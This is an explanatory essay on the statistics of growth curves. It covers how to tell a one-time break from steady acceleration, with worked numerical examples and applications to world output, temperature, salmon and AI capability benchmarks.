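# Distinguishing a discrete break from smooth acceleration in growth series

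## What it means for growth to break or to accelerate

A growth series records a growing quantity at successive dates, such as the population of a country, the output of the world economy or the best score of any AI system on a test. When growth speeds up, it can usually be described either as a break, where a steady rate gives way to a higher steady rate at some date, or as an acceleration, where the rate rises all along. The two are hard to tell apart because both can fit the past almost equally well, even when they give very different forecasts.

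The distinction matters to economists because the conventional expectation for this century is world growth of 2.5 percent a year or less, while a model of accelerating growth can give a very different forecast. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted such a model to twelve thousand years of output, and the resulting curve goes to infinity, with a median date of 2047. The distinction matters to AI forecasters because a given level of capability arrives much sooner if progress keeps accelerating than if it has settled at a new steady rate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also warns that very large jumps from one model to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

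### Growth rate, doubling time and the log scale

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional change per unit of time. A village of 1,000 people that gains 90 in a year and a city of a million that gains 90,000 are both growing at 9 percent a year. Growth at a constant rate is called exponential, and the quantity always takes the same time to double, whatever its size. This doubling time is about 8 years at 9 percent a year and about 4 years at 19 percent. For rates of a few percent a year, dividing 70 by the percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years.

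A steady doubling time is a rough test for exponential growth. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Exponential growth* gives the example of a newspaper reader in the spring of 2020 who notices that the count of covid cases seems to have doubled between 23 and 26 February, and then watches whether it keeps doubling every three days.

The better test uses logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a quantity goes up by one each time the quantity doubles, whether from 100 to 200 or from 100,000 to 200,000. On a log scale, equal distances up the axis stand for multiplication by the same factor, so anything that grows by a constant factor in each period lies on a straight line. MathBench's *Log transform straightens out exponential growth* explains this using a population of bacteria. The slope of the line is the growth rate, so the line bends upward if the rate rises.

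This test does not work on a linear scale, where every exponential curve looks as if it has just taken off, wherever the graph ends. People who cite the steep part as evidence of acceleration are often looking at a constant growth rate.

### One record, two readings

Suppose someone measures a quantity every eight years and gets 100, 183, 400, 1,467 and 6,400. The quantity doubles twice in the first sixteen years and four times in the next sixteen, so its average doubling time falls from 8 years to 4. The question is whether growth sped up all at once or gradually.

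One reading is that the doubling time fell all at once in year 16, from 8 years to 4, and has stayed there since. The other is that the growth rate has risen by the same small amount every year, with no particular change in year 16. On this reading, the doubling time was 16 years at the start, a little over 5 by the middle of the record and 3.2 at the end. The figures of 8 and 4 years correspond to the average growth rate in each half.

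| Year | Recorded | One break, in year 16 | Steady quickening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 183 | 200 | 168 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 24 | 1,467 | 1,600 | 1,345 |
| 32 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 40 | | 25,600 | 43,054 |
| 48 | | 102,400 | 409,600 |
| 64 | | 1,638,400 | 104,857,600 |

Both curves pass exactly through three of the five measurements. At the other two, the break curve is 9 percent too high and the acceleration curve is 8 percent too low. If the measurements are accurate only to within about 10 percent, nobody could tell from these data which curve is right.

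The forecasts, however, diverge quickly. Eight years past the end of the data, the quickening curve is two-thirds higher than the break curve. It is four times as high after sixteen years and 64 times as high after thirty-two, a forecast as long as the record itself. The forecasts for year 64 remain at least thirty-fold apart even when each curve is adjusted to lie as close as possible to all five points, which reduces the largest miss to about 6 percent for both.

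### Breaks, superexponential growth and S-curves

A break is a change that happens at a single date, the breakpoint. The growth rate may change, as in the example, which produces a kink in the log plot. The level may change instead. If the quantity doubled overnight and then continued to grow at its old rate, doubling every 8 years, the log plot would show two parallel lines with a step between them. Some breaks change both the level and the rate.

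Growth is superexponential when the rate itself rises over time, whatever the exact formula. Roodman summarizes the long-run history of the world economy as "The growth rate has grown". World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Some superexponential formulas, including the one behind Roodman's date of 2047, reach infinity at a finite date. Others stay finite at every date, contrary to what many readers assume, and Ord thinks that recent models of AI progress have neglected them. The quickening curve in the table is one of these, so it never reaches infinity even though its growth rate never stops rising.

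An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, as a population does when it runs short of food or space. On an ordinary graph, the first half of the S gets steeper, so it is easy to mistake for acceleration. But the proportional growth rate of the simple S-curve (the logistic curve) falls from the beginning, at first so slightly that noise hides the decline. A long run of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that it will continue. Ord points out that exponential growth is often a good model of how a process starts, but that a longer view later shows it was the bottom of an S. The same may be true of superexponential growth.

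### Fit, residuals, likelihood and overfitting

The fit of a curve is how close it comes to the data. A residual is the gap between a measurement and the curve at that date. In year 8 of the invented series, the measurement is 183, so the residual is −17 for the break curve and +15 for the acceleration curve.

Both the size and the pattern of the residuals matter. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in the OTexts chapter *Evaluating the regression model*, advise plotting them, because residuals from the right curve should scatter randomly, and a visible pattern suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Roodman gives an example in a comment on an essay about economic history and the singularity. If an S-curve has world population levelling off after 1950, when in fact it kept climbing, every residual after 1950 will be positive. An analyst who says only that population equals the S-curve plus some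 error can never be wrong, since the error term covers whatever the curve misses. Roodman remarks that by this standard the Manhattan skyline would fit too. The claim becomes testable once the analyst says how the errors should behave, for instance that each is independent of the last.

A curve, together with a description of the errors, gives a probability for every possible record. The curve's likelihood is the probability it gives to the record we have. *Likelihood, and Maximum Likelihood, in Statistics* (Shalizi, 2026) describes this as the probability of "observing what we did observe". A higher likelihood means that the data are less surprising if the curve is true. Whether the curve is probably true also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. In the invented series, the two curves miss by the same factor in opposite directions, at the same two dates. If measurements are as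 likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, the curves have equal likelihoods, and the record gives no reason to prefer either. But if the measurements were accurate to 1 percent, a 9 percent miss would be close to impossible, and we would have reason to doubt both curves.

Choosing the curve with the highest likelihood can lead to overfitting, because a curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are measurements can always match them exactly. For the invented series, a curve with five adjustable numbers (a fourth-degree polynomial in the logarithm) passes through all five points. Extended forward, it has the quantity dropping from 6,400 to about 1,700 by year 48 and to practically nothing by year 64, which no one looking at the record would expect. The curve fits the small errors in years 8 and 24 as though they were part of the process, and the resulting bends determine the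 forecast.

The same worry applies, to a lesser extent, to the choice between a break and steady acceleration. The acceleration curve has three parameters (a starting level, a starting growth rate and the yearly rise in that rate), while the break curve has four (a starting level, two growth rates and the date of the break). The break curve can therefore fit noise a little more easily, so a slightly better fit from it should count for less.

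### Three separate questions

"Growth has accelerated" can mean that growth sped up at all, that it sped up suddenly, or that it will keep speeding up. Evidence that settles one of these claims often does not help settle the others.

To show that growth sped up, it is enough to rule out a constant rate. In the invented series, the best straight line on the log plot puts year 16 at about 585, but the recorded value is 400, and no reasonable measurement error explains that gap. Real records can be much harder to judge, as the dispute about global warming shows. That dispute is about whether the warming rate, in degrees per decade, has risen, so a constant rate appears as a straight line on a plain graph of temperature, and no log plot is needed. One team, with data to 2023, could not detect a recent surge. Another, with data to 2024, reported acceleration with more than 98 percent confidence.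 Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, reanalysed five temperature datasets from 1970 to 2025 and found a rising rate in all five, provided the analysis allowed for El Niño and the solar cycle. But repeating a test every month as the record grows raises the chance of a false alarm, and after a correction for this, only three of the five datasets still showed acceleration under the two curves of fixed shape.

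A structural-break test, which looks for a date at which the rate changed, cannot establish whether the change was sudden. Vera-Valdés proves that if the true trend bends upward continuously, with no break, such a test will, given enough data, still report a break and give a date for it. A positive result is therefore good evidence that the rate was not constant but very poor evidence that anything happened on that date. In the invented series, the test might well return year 16 under either reading.

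In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the essay Roodman was commenting on, Garfinkel is confident that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this rise continued a long-running acceleration. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. For AI, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, but the new rate remains uncertain because several curves of different shapes fitted each measure well.

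Whether growth changed suddenly or gradually in the past does not settle whether it will keep accelerating. Garfinkel does think there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off. Roodman is willing to believe that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that the episodes may all be behind us, but denies that the second claim follows from the first. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated growth as a series of breaks, describing the history of world output as a combination of three exponential modes, yet a later version of the paper suggested a further mode in which output would double in days or weeks. A growth rate that has risen smoothly for a century may also stop rising next year.

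Even when the curves are known to be smooth, the record may not show which one to extend. Vera-Valdés compared a warming rate that rises by a fixed amount each year with one that rises by less each year. Over the 56 years of data, the two are nearly indistinguishable. By 2050, the first gives temperatures about 0.2 °C higher, but the margins of error still overlap.

People who forecast further acceleration usually rely on reasons from outside the growth data. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, an essay on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, gives an example. Its most persuasive argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that a system that can do a week of real work can perhaps do a year of it by doing one week's work after another, so later doublings should come more easily than early ones. The essay partly accepts this argument, but notes that week-long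 test tasks may be much easier than a week of an actual job.

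## The candidate growth curves and what each predicts

Two curves closely fit the invented record in the last section, and many others would have fit about as well. Analysts of growth mostly choose among the nine families below, one of which has two versions. In the formulas, y is the level of the quantity, t is time, τ is the date of a break and ln is the natural logarithm. The growth rate g is the slope of ln y, so a g of 0.03 means about 3 percent a year. The parameter counts exclude the parameters that describe the noise.

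| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Growth rate over time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | ln y = a + bt | 2 | constant at b | the same doubling time for ever |
| Piecewise exponential, no jump | ln y = a + bt + d·max(0, t − τ) | 4 | b, then b + d | exponential at the latest rate |
| Piecewise exponential with a jump | the same, plus h after τ | 5 | b, then b + d | exponential at the latest rate, from the shifted level |
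| Sum of n exponentials | y = A₁e^(g₁t) + … + Aₙe^(gₙt) | 2n | climbs towards the fastest rate | in the end, exponential at the fastest rate |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | ln y = a + bt + ct² | 3 | b + 2ct | ever faster, but finite at every date |
| Double exponential | ln y = a + b·e^(ct) | 3 | bc·e^(ct) | ever faster, but finite at every date |
| Power law | y = k(t − t₀)^p | 3 | p/(t − t₀), which falls | growth without limit, at an ever lower rate |
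| Hyperbolic | y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B) | 3 | 1/(B(T − t)) | infinity at date T |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | 3 | falls from r to 0 | the ceiling K |
| Succession of n logistics | the sum of n such curves | 3n | rises and falls in waves | the sum of the ceilings |

When growth speeds up at a break without a jump, the curve is the larger of two exponentials at each date, and they cross at the break date τ. With a jump, the two exponentials need not meet at τ, so that version needs a fifth parameter.

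The quadratic is the "steady quickening" curve of the last section. Because its growth rate rises by 2c each year, the rate is negative far enough in the past. The quadratic through the invented record falls from 100 in year −16 to a minimum of 84 eight years before the record starts. The break curve is at only 25 in year −16, so a single old measurement, even a poor one, would distinguish the two curves.

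In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Roodman notes that a 1988 model by the economist Ronald Lee, in which population and technology reinforce each other, has double-exponential solutions. A curve's name can mislead because it depends on the scale of the data. When the data are logarithms of the length of task an AI system can complete, the "exponential" among Epoch AI's candidates is a double exponential in task length itself.

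### The hyperbola and its date of infinity

Exponential growth needs no interaction between the parts of a system. If two populations each grow at 2 percent, so does their sum. But people copy each other's inventions, and a larger population has more inventors to copy, so there is some reason to let the growth rate depend on the level:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here B measures how strongly scale matters. Each doubling of y multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. Since the growth rate is (dy/dt)/y, the equation also says that dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Collecting the y terms on one side and integrating from the starting level y₀ gives

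y₀^(−B) − y^(−B) = sBt

If B is positive, y^(−B) shrinks towards zero as y grows, so the left side can never exceed y₀^(−B). It gets there only when y is infinite, and that happens at the finite date T = y₀^(−B)/(sB). In terms of T, the equation becomes y^(−B) = sB(T − t), which rearranges into the formula in the table. Putting it back into s·y^B gives a growth rate of 1/(B(T − t)), and therefore

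time left to infinity = 1/(B × growth rate)

The formula for the time left includes neither s nor the level of y. With B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, and growth of 3 percent a year, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. At 2 percent growth, it would be about 91 years.

For much of that time, growth does not look very unusual. Halfway through, it has doubled to 6 percent, and output is 3.5 times its starting level, compared with 2.5 times if growth had stayed at 3 percent. With ten years to go, growth is 18 percent.

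Sixty-one years is much longer than the 28 years between 2019 and Roodman's median date of 2047. The two differ because Roodman's forecast starts from the level of output in 2019, and its growth rate is calculated from that level. With 28 years remaining, the formula gives a growth rate of roughly 6.5 percent in 2019, but the doubling of output between 2000 and 2019 implies less than 4 percent a year. Anyone using the formula should therefore say whether the growth rate was observed or calculated from the curve.

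In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a "doomsday" that has now passed. Roodman suggests reading such a date as a sign of where growth is heading. In his reading, output will not become infinite, but it may become very large, or the system may break down first.

The same equation covers two other curves in the table. With B = 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. With B below zero, the growth rate falls as the level rises, and the solution is a power law with exponent p = −1/B. When B = −1, the same amount is added every year, which gives a straight line on an ordinary graph. This linear curve is a serious candidate for some economic series. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and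 periods that total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) grows additively rather than exponentially.

### Why some accelerating curves stay finite

Whether a curve reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how quickly its doubling times shrink. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, the doublings take 19, 13, 9 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit within 61 years.

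On a double exponential, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of that series grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. The quadratic's doubling times shrink even more slowly.

The table below gives forecasts as multiples of today's level. Every curve has a growth rate of 3 percent today. On the last four, the rate is also rising at the pace of the hyperbola with B = 0.55, about 0.05 percentage points a year.

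| Curve | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with p = 1 (a straight line) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Logistic, now at a tenth of its ceiling | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Sum of two exponentials (1 and about 5.5 percent) | 2.0 | 4.8 | 13 |
| Quadratic in the logarithm | 2.0 | 4.9 | 15 |
| Double exponential | 2.0 | 5.5 | 22 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 4,300 |

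The four accelerating curves are still within about 3 percent of each other after twenty years, but after sixty years one is more than three hundred times as high as another.

### S-curves, alone and in succession

On a logistic curve the growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so it falls linearly from r as the quantity y rises toward its ceiling K. The rate has fallen by only a tenth when y is a tenth of K, and by half when y is half of K.

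Part of an economy can follow a logistic curve while the whole grows exponentially. Hanson notes that some economic processes are usually growing much faster than the economy around them, and that they almost always slow down once the size of the total economy limits them.

New S-curves may also start as old ones level off. Suppose each curve has ten times the ceiling of the last and starts ten years after it. On a log plot, the total then wobbles about a straight line, so over a long period it looks exponential. If each gap is instead half the last, going from ten years to five to two and a half and so on, the total grows faster than exponentially, and infinitely many curves would start within twenty years.

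The forecast depends on waves that may not yet be visible in the record. The total levels off at the sum of the waves' ceilings unless another wave begins, in which case growth resumes. Fitting three waves also takes nine parameters, more than many growth records have enough data to estimate.

### Plotting the growth rate against the level

A plot of growth rate against level leaves out time. An exponential is a flat line on this plot, whatever its rate. A hyperbola rises because its growth rate is s·y^B, and it becomes a straight line with slope B if both axes are logarithmic. A break in the rate is a step from one flat stretch to a higher one. A power law slopes downward, and a logistic stays nearly flat, then drops as it approaches its ceiling.

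The other two accelerating curves lie in between. For the double exponential, the growth rate is c(ln y − a), which plots as a straight line if only the level axis is logarithmic. For the quadratic, the growth rate is the square root of b² + 4c(ln y − a), which keeps rising but more and more slowly on the same axes.

The usual alternative is to plot the level against the time remaining until some future date, with both axes logarithmic. A hyperbola then appears as a straight line only if the chosen date is the one at which it reaches infinity. Hanson, who plotted world output both ways, counted years back from 2050 and admits that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The growth-rate plot needs no such date, but it is noisier because each growth rate comes from the difference between two measurements. If two measurements eight years apart are wrong by 10 percent in opposite directions, the growth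 rate between them is wrong by about 2.5 percentage points a year.

Hanson's growth-rate plot of world output has a rough stair-step shape. He suggests the steps could be real if a faster mode of growth is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size. The break would then depend on the economy's size rather than the date. Statisticians can model such a break with threshold autoregression, which Tong (2026) describes in *A Note on Threshold Principle, Artificial Neural Network Connections and Econometric Legacy*. In these models, a series follows one linear rule while some variable is below a threshold and another rule above it. If a quantity has only ever risen, it has crossed each level once, so we cannot tell from its history whether growth changed because it was year 16 or because the quantity had reached 400. The two explanations would predict different growth if the quantity fell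 back below 400.

### How a staircase turns into a hyperbola

The growth rate of a sum of exponentials is the average of the separate rates, weighted by each term's share of the total. With two terms, the share of the faster one is

1/(1 + e^(−(g₂ − g₁)(t − τ)))

where τ is the date at which the terms are equal. This is a logistic curve, so the growth rate moves from g₁ to g₂ along an S. The move is slow unless the rates are far apart. With rates of 1 and 5.5 percent, the faster term needs 98 years to go from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths. It is there all along, though, and Hanson notes that one might find a new growth mode in small quantities well before it affects total growth.

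Suppose that the sum has more terms, each growing k times as fast as the one before, and that a new term takes over whenever y has grown m-fold. The growth-rate plot is then a staircase that climbs, on average, along the hyperbola's line, with slope B = ln k/ln m. If the growth rate doubles each time output quadruples, B is 0.5. If growth starts at 3 percent a year, the stages last 46, 23, 12 years and so on, and the infinite series of stages takes 92 years in total.

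For B = 1 and s = 1, the hyperbola 1/(T − t) exactly equals the integral of e^(−gT)·e^(gt) over all growth rates g from zero to infinity. So it is a sum of exponentials of every positive rate, in which the faster ones start out smaller.

Roodman makes the same connection when he notes that Hanson's model, although built from exponentials, would end in a singularity if the cascade of growth modes continued. But a sum of finitely many exponentials never reaches infinity in finite time, and its growth rate settles at that of the last term. So the two models can describe the same past and differ only in whether they predict another, faster mode.

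### Models that contain both a gradual change and a sudden one

In a plain sum of two exponentials, the growth rates dictate how fast the transition goes. Hanson removes this restriction by combining the modes as

y = (y₁^a + y₂^a)^(1/a)

The extra parameter a multiplies the speed of the transition. At a = 1 the formula is the plain sum. As a goes to infinity, y approaches the larger of the two modes at each date, a piecewise exponential without a jump. As a goes to zero, the transition becomes infinitely slow. Hanson interprets a high value as the new mode replacing the old one and a low value as the two complementing each other. His fit gives a = 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Combining n modes takes 3n − 1 parameters.

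Econometricians arrived at much the same device from another direction. Hillebrand, Medeiros and Xu (2012), in *Asymptotic Theory for Regressions with Smoothly Changing Parameters*, study regressions whose coefficients shift over time along a logistic curve. Applied to a growth rate, the model is

g(t) = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁)/(1 + e^(−γ(t − τ)))

The parameter γ sets the speed of the change, and the model has five parameters including the starting level. At γ = 0, the fraction is one-half at every date, so growth is constant. If γ is small, growth changes gradually over the whole record. As γ goes to infinity, all the change happens at τ and the model becomes a structural break. Hanson's formula for two modes is the same model, with γ = a(g₂ − g₁).

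A growth curve can also blend two trend lines instead of two growth rates. In *Unit roots and smooth transitions*, Leybourne, Newbold and Vougas (1998) extend the abrupt break in a linear trend to allow a gradual move from one trend to another. Greenaway, Leybourne and Sapsford (1997), in *Modeling Growth (and Liberalization) Using Smooth Transitions Analysis*, used smooth transitions to re-examine long-run growth in developing countries without imposing discrete changes.

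Blending the two lines, however, produces a curve that passes through the corner where they meet and so bulges on either side of it, as Ferreira and Zocchi (2020) explain in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*. The data often show no such bulge. In a growth series, the bulge makes the growth rate dip before rising, then overshoot. In the version that uses a hyperbolic tangent, a growth rate changing from 2 to 4 percent first falls to 1.8 percent, then rises to 4.2 percent before settling at 4. An analyst unaware of this might mistake the overshoot for a temporary boom.

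The bent cable avoids the bulge and is easier to picture. It consists of two straight lines joined by a quadratic bend, and Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge (2006) work out its theory in *Bent-Cable Regression Theory and Applications*. For a growth series it reads

ln y = a + bt + d·q(t)

where q is 0 before the bend, (t − τ + w)²/(4w) during it and t − τ afterwards. The bend runs from τ − w to τ + w. The growth rate is flat, then climbs in a straight line, then is flat again. There are five parameters: a, b, d, τ and w.

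The break curve and the quadratic for the invented record are both bent cables, with bends of different width w. The break curve has w = 0, which makes a sharp kink in year 16, while the quadratic's bend covers the whole record. Whether the change was sudden or gradual therefore depends on how large w is. The bent cable does not settle the forecast, because when the bend runs up to the last data point, the data don't show where it will end.

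Chiu and colleagues compared a gradual bend with a sharp break in the numbers of sockeye salmon in Rivers Inlet, British Columbia, which collapsed in the 1990s. The best fit to the 21 observations has a bend lasting from 1986 to 1998, but a sharp break in 1993 is also highly consistent with the data, as is a quadratic with no straight part. People who believe the decline began suddenly will look for a single event around 1993, while a gradual decline suggests causes that acted over years.

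A laboratory experiment on water flowing down an incline gave a much clearer result. It had only 29 observations, but they showed very little scatter, and the fit ruled out a sharp kink with more than 98 percent confidence.

A total can follow a smooth curve even if its components change abruptly. Ferreira and Zocchi show that averaging over sharp breaks at random dates produces a smooth transition. If the dates are spread evenly over an interval, the result is exactly the bent cable. Ekner and Nejstgaard (2013) give the economic version in *Parameter identification in the logistic STAR model*, noting that even if everyone switches behaviour abruptly, they are unlikely to all do it at once. So an industry could show a gradual rise in growth even if each factory electrified overnight, as long as they did so in different years.

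The speed parameter is hard to estimate in all these models, because only observations made during the transition carry information about it, and a fast transition leaves few of them. In simulations with 100 to 300 observations, Hillebrand and colleagues estimated the date of the change quite precisely but the speed poorly. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026), which models series of shares that add up to one, reports that very slow transitions were hard to distinguish from a linear trend. When transitions were nearly instantaneous, with a true speed of 3.0, its speed estimates were too low by 1.86 on average, although its estimates of the size of the change were about right.

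Ekner and Nejstgaard simulated a fast but smooth transition in a threshold model, then compared the smooth and abrupt models using a score that penalizes extra parameters. Even with 100,000 observations, the abrupt model scored better 94 percent of the time. When they moved the threshold away from the series' average, 10,000 observations were enough to detect the smooth transition. Few growth series have even a few hundred observations, so a better score for the abrupt model is weak evidence of an abrupt change. A better score for the smooth model is stronger evidence of a smooth change, because the smooth model never scored better when the true change was abrupt.

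### Which models contain which

One model is nested in another if the larger model reproduces it at particular parameter values. The larger model then always fits at least as well, even if the smaller one is true.

The exponential is a special case or limit of nearly every other curve here. It is the quadratic with c = 0, the piecewise exponential with no change at τ, the sum of exponentials with only one term, and the solution of g = s·y^B with B = 0. It is also the limit of the logistic as the ceiling goes to infinity, and of the double exponential as c goes to zero while the product bc stays fixed. The break without a jump is a special case of the break with a jump, and a single logistic is a special case of a succession of logistics. The five-parameter smooth transition includes the sum of two exponentials as a special case, and approaches the break without a jump as the transition speed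 goes to infinity.

Standard tests for nested models do not apply to some of these cases without modification, because they assume that the data can pin down every parameter. If growth never changed, the date and speed of the change are undefined, and any values fit equally well. *Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence* (2026) describes a related problem in which the transition date drops out of the model as the speed goes to zero.

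The quadratic, the double exponential and the hyperbola are not nested in one another. None of them is nested in a piecewise exponential, and none contains a piecewise exponential with a real break. Comparing a break with steady acceleration therefore usually means comparing non-nested models. The bent cable is an exception because its special cases include both the break without a jump and, over the span of the record, the quadratic.

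## Choosing the scale, the noise model and the data points

Before fitting any of these curves, an analyst has to choose a scale for measuring the gaps between curve and data, a noise model and a set of data points. Each of these choices can determine whether growth appears to have sped up.

### Raw values or logarithms

The usual way to fit a curve is least squares, which means choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The residuals can be differences in the quantity itself or in its logarithm. The table shows the results of fitting a plain exponential both ways to the invented record from the first section.

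| Year | Recorded | Exponential fitted to raw values | Exponential fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 73 |
| 8 | 183 | 84 | 207 |
| 16 | 400 | 356 | 585 |
| 24 | 1,467 | 1,509 | 1,656 |
| 32 | 6,400 | 6,394 | 4,685 |
| 48 | | 114,900 | 37,500 |

The raw fit accounts for 99.9 percent of the variance and comes within 6 units of the last measurement, but its curve starts at 20, when the quantity was 100. An analyst who checked only the variance and the last measurement would report constant growth, with a doubling time of 3.8 years. The log fit is never off by a factor as large as that fivefold error at the start. Its curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as we would expect if the growth rate had risen.

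The raw fit hides the speed-up because squaring the errors gives the largest values almost all the weight. A 10 percent miss in year 32 adds 4,096 times as much to the sum of squared errors as a 10 percent miss in year 0. Deleting the first three measurements would only change the doubling time from 3.84 to 3.76 years.

Raw units also favor the acceleration curve over the break curve, although the two fit about equally well on logarithms. On raw values, the squared errors add up to about 18,000 for the break and 15,100 for the acceleration, and over 98 percent of each total comes from year 24. The acceleration curve does better only because it passes below the measurements, and an underestimate is off by fewer units than an overestimate by the same factor.

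Least squares on logarithms suits errors that are a constant percentage of the value, while least squares on raw values suits errors of a constant absolute size. Errors in most growing quantities are closer to a constant percentage, but fitting logarithms can give too much weight to unreliable early figures. Roodman's figures for world output have an uncertainty of about 1 percent for 2000, 25 percent for 1700 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, so Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third as much weight as the modern ones.

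The choice of scale has already affected forecasts of AI progress. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, rates each system by its time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It fits an exponential trend to the logarithms of these horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the raw horizons and reports a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledges that the two fits are not directly comparable.

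### Errors that vanish and shocks that last

A figure can fall off the curve because a clerk misread a ledger, which doesn't affect the next figure, or because a plague killed a quarter of the population, after which growth starts from the smaller number.

Whether disturbances last has a large effect on how easily we can detect a speed-up. Suppose growth averages 3 percent a year for sixteen years and 5 percent for the next sixteen, with a typical disturbance of 5 percent each year. If each disturbance vanishes by the next year, we can fit a line to each half and estimate the rise in growth with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.4 percentage points. The rise of 2 points is then more than five standard errors, and few people would attribute it to chance. If the disturbances last, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the same rise is little more than one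 standard error and could easily be due to chance.

When shocks last, the estimate of average growth over a period depends only on the first and last levels, so the measurements in between do not make it more precise. Such a series also wanders from its trend for years, producing stretches of apparently fast and slow growth even if the trend has not changed. An analyst who assumes that shocks fade will therefore find too many breaks. Economists disagree about which assumption suits output per person in rich countries. Roodman notes that research going back to Nelson and Plosser in 1982 favours lasting shocks, while other research challenges this view.

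Studies of the very long run have handled this in three ways. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the level of world population as a function of time. This method treats each departure from the curve as an independent error, so with one data point per century, a plague that keeps population low for three centuries is counted as three separate errors.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer instead fitted the growth rate between each pair of observations, taking the earlier population as given. The plague then counts only once, in the interval when it struck, because the model predicts later growth from the reduced population.

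Roodman argues that Kremer's method is still inconsistent when growth depends on the level. Imagine a quantity that starts at 1 and has a growth rate in each five-year step of 10 percent times its level. Without shocks, it reaches 1.10 and then 1.22. If luck adds 20 percentage points to growth in the first step, it reaches 1.30, grows by 13 percent in the second and ends at 1.47. This path is 18 percent ahead after one step and 20 percent ahead after two, with no further luck. Kremer's method ignores this compounding because it just adds an error to the predicted growth rate, whatever the length of the interval. It therefore can't be correct for both five-year and ten-year growth. Roodman thinks it may also understate how often extreme outcomes happen.

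Roodman's alternative is a diffusion, a model in which a small random shock arrives at every instant and changes the level from which growth continues:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth from the last section, δ is a constant rate of appreciation (or depreciation, if negative), and dW is the random shock. The equation describes growth at each instant, so it implies a probability distribution for growth over a decade or a millennium without any further assumption. This is useful because the gaps between data points range from ten years to thousands. Changing the variable to Y^(−B) turns the equation into one with a known solution, so Roodman could calculate the likelihood exactly.

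To compare the two methods, Roodman simulated histories from the diffusion, sampled each at 36 dates spaced like the real ones, and estimated B both ways. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with the diffusion and 0.136 with Kremer's method. As Roodman acknowledges, the diffusion was bound to do better on data it had generated, but the experiment shows how much precision Kremer's method would lose if shocks carry forward.

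The diffusion also makes the strong assumption that its random term is proportional to Y^(1+B/2), so proportional shocks get larger as output grows. With B = 0.55, these shocks would be about 19 times as large in 2019 as in 10,000 BCE. Roodman chose this form because it makes the equation solvable, and warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been.

Measurements can also share an error. METR estimates every horizon from the same set of about 230 tasks. If its researchers have overestimated how long the longest tasks take people, the recent horizons will all be too high, while the older ones, which depend mostly on short tasks, will be about right. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR research note, found that reasonable alternatives to METR's formula relating task length to success lowered recent horizons by up to 35 percent and generally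 affected earlier ones less. An error like this bends the trend, and testing more AI systems on the same tasks will not average it out.

### When the quantity has no natural unit

Units of population and money keep their meaning as the quantity grows, but units on an index of AI capability may not. Suppose an index reads 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 at equal intervals, so the rate of progress doubles after the third reading. If we rescale the index so that the first two units count double, the readings become 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the break disappears, though the ranking of systems stays the same. Unless we have evidence from outside the index about how large each step is, we have no reason to prefer either version.

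Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. We need a scale with equal steps to say that progress is accelerating.

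The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale built from many benchmarks, tries to provide equal steps. It predicts each score with the formula

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger systems from weaker ones. With α = 1, going from 27 to 50 percent takes one unit of capability, and going from 50 to 88 percent takes two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, point out that the method uses no information about dates and say that it can detect rapid accelerations.

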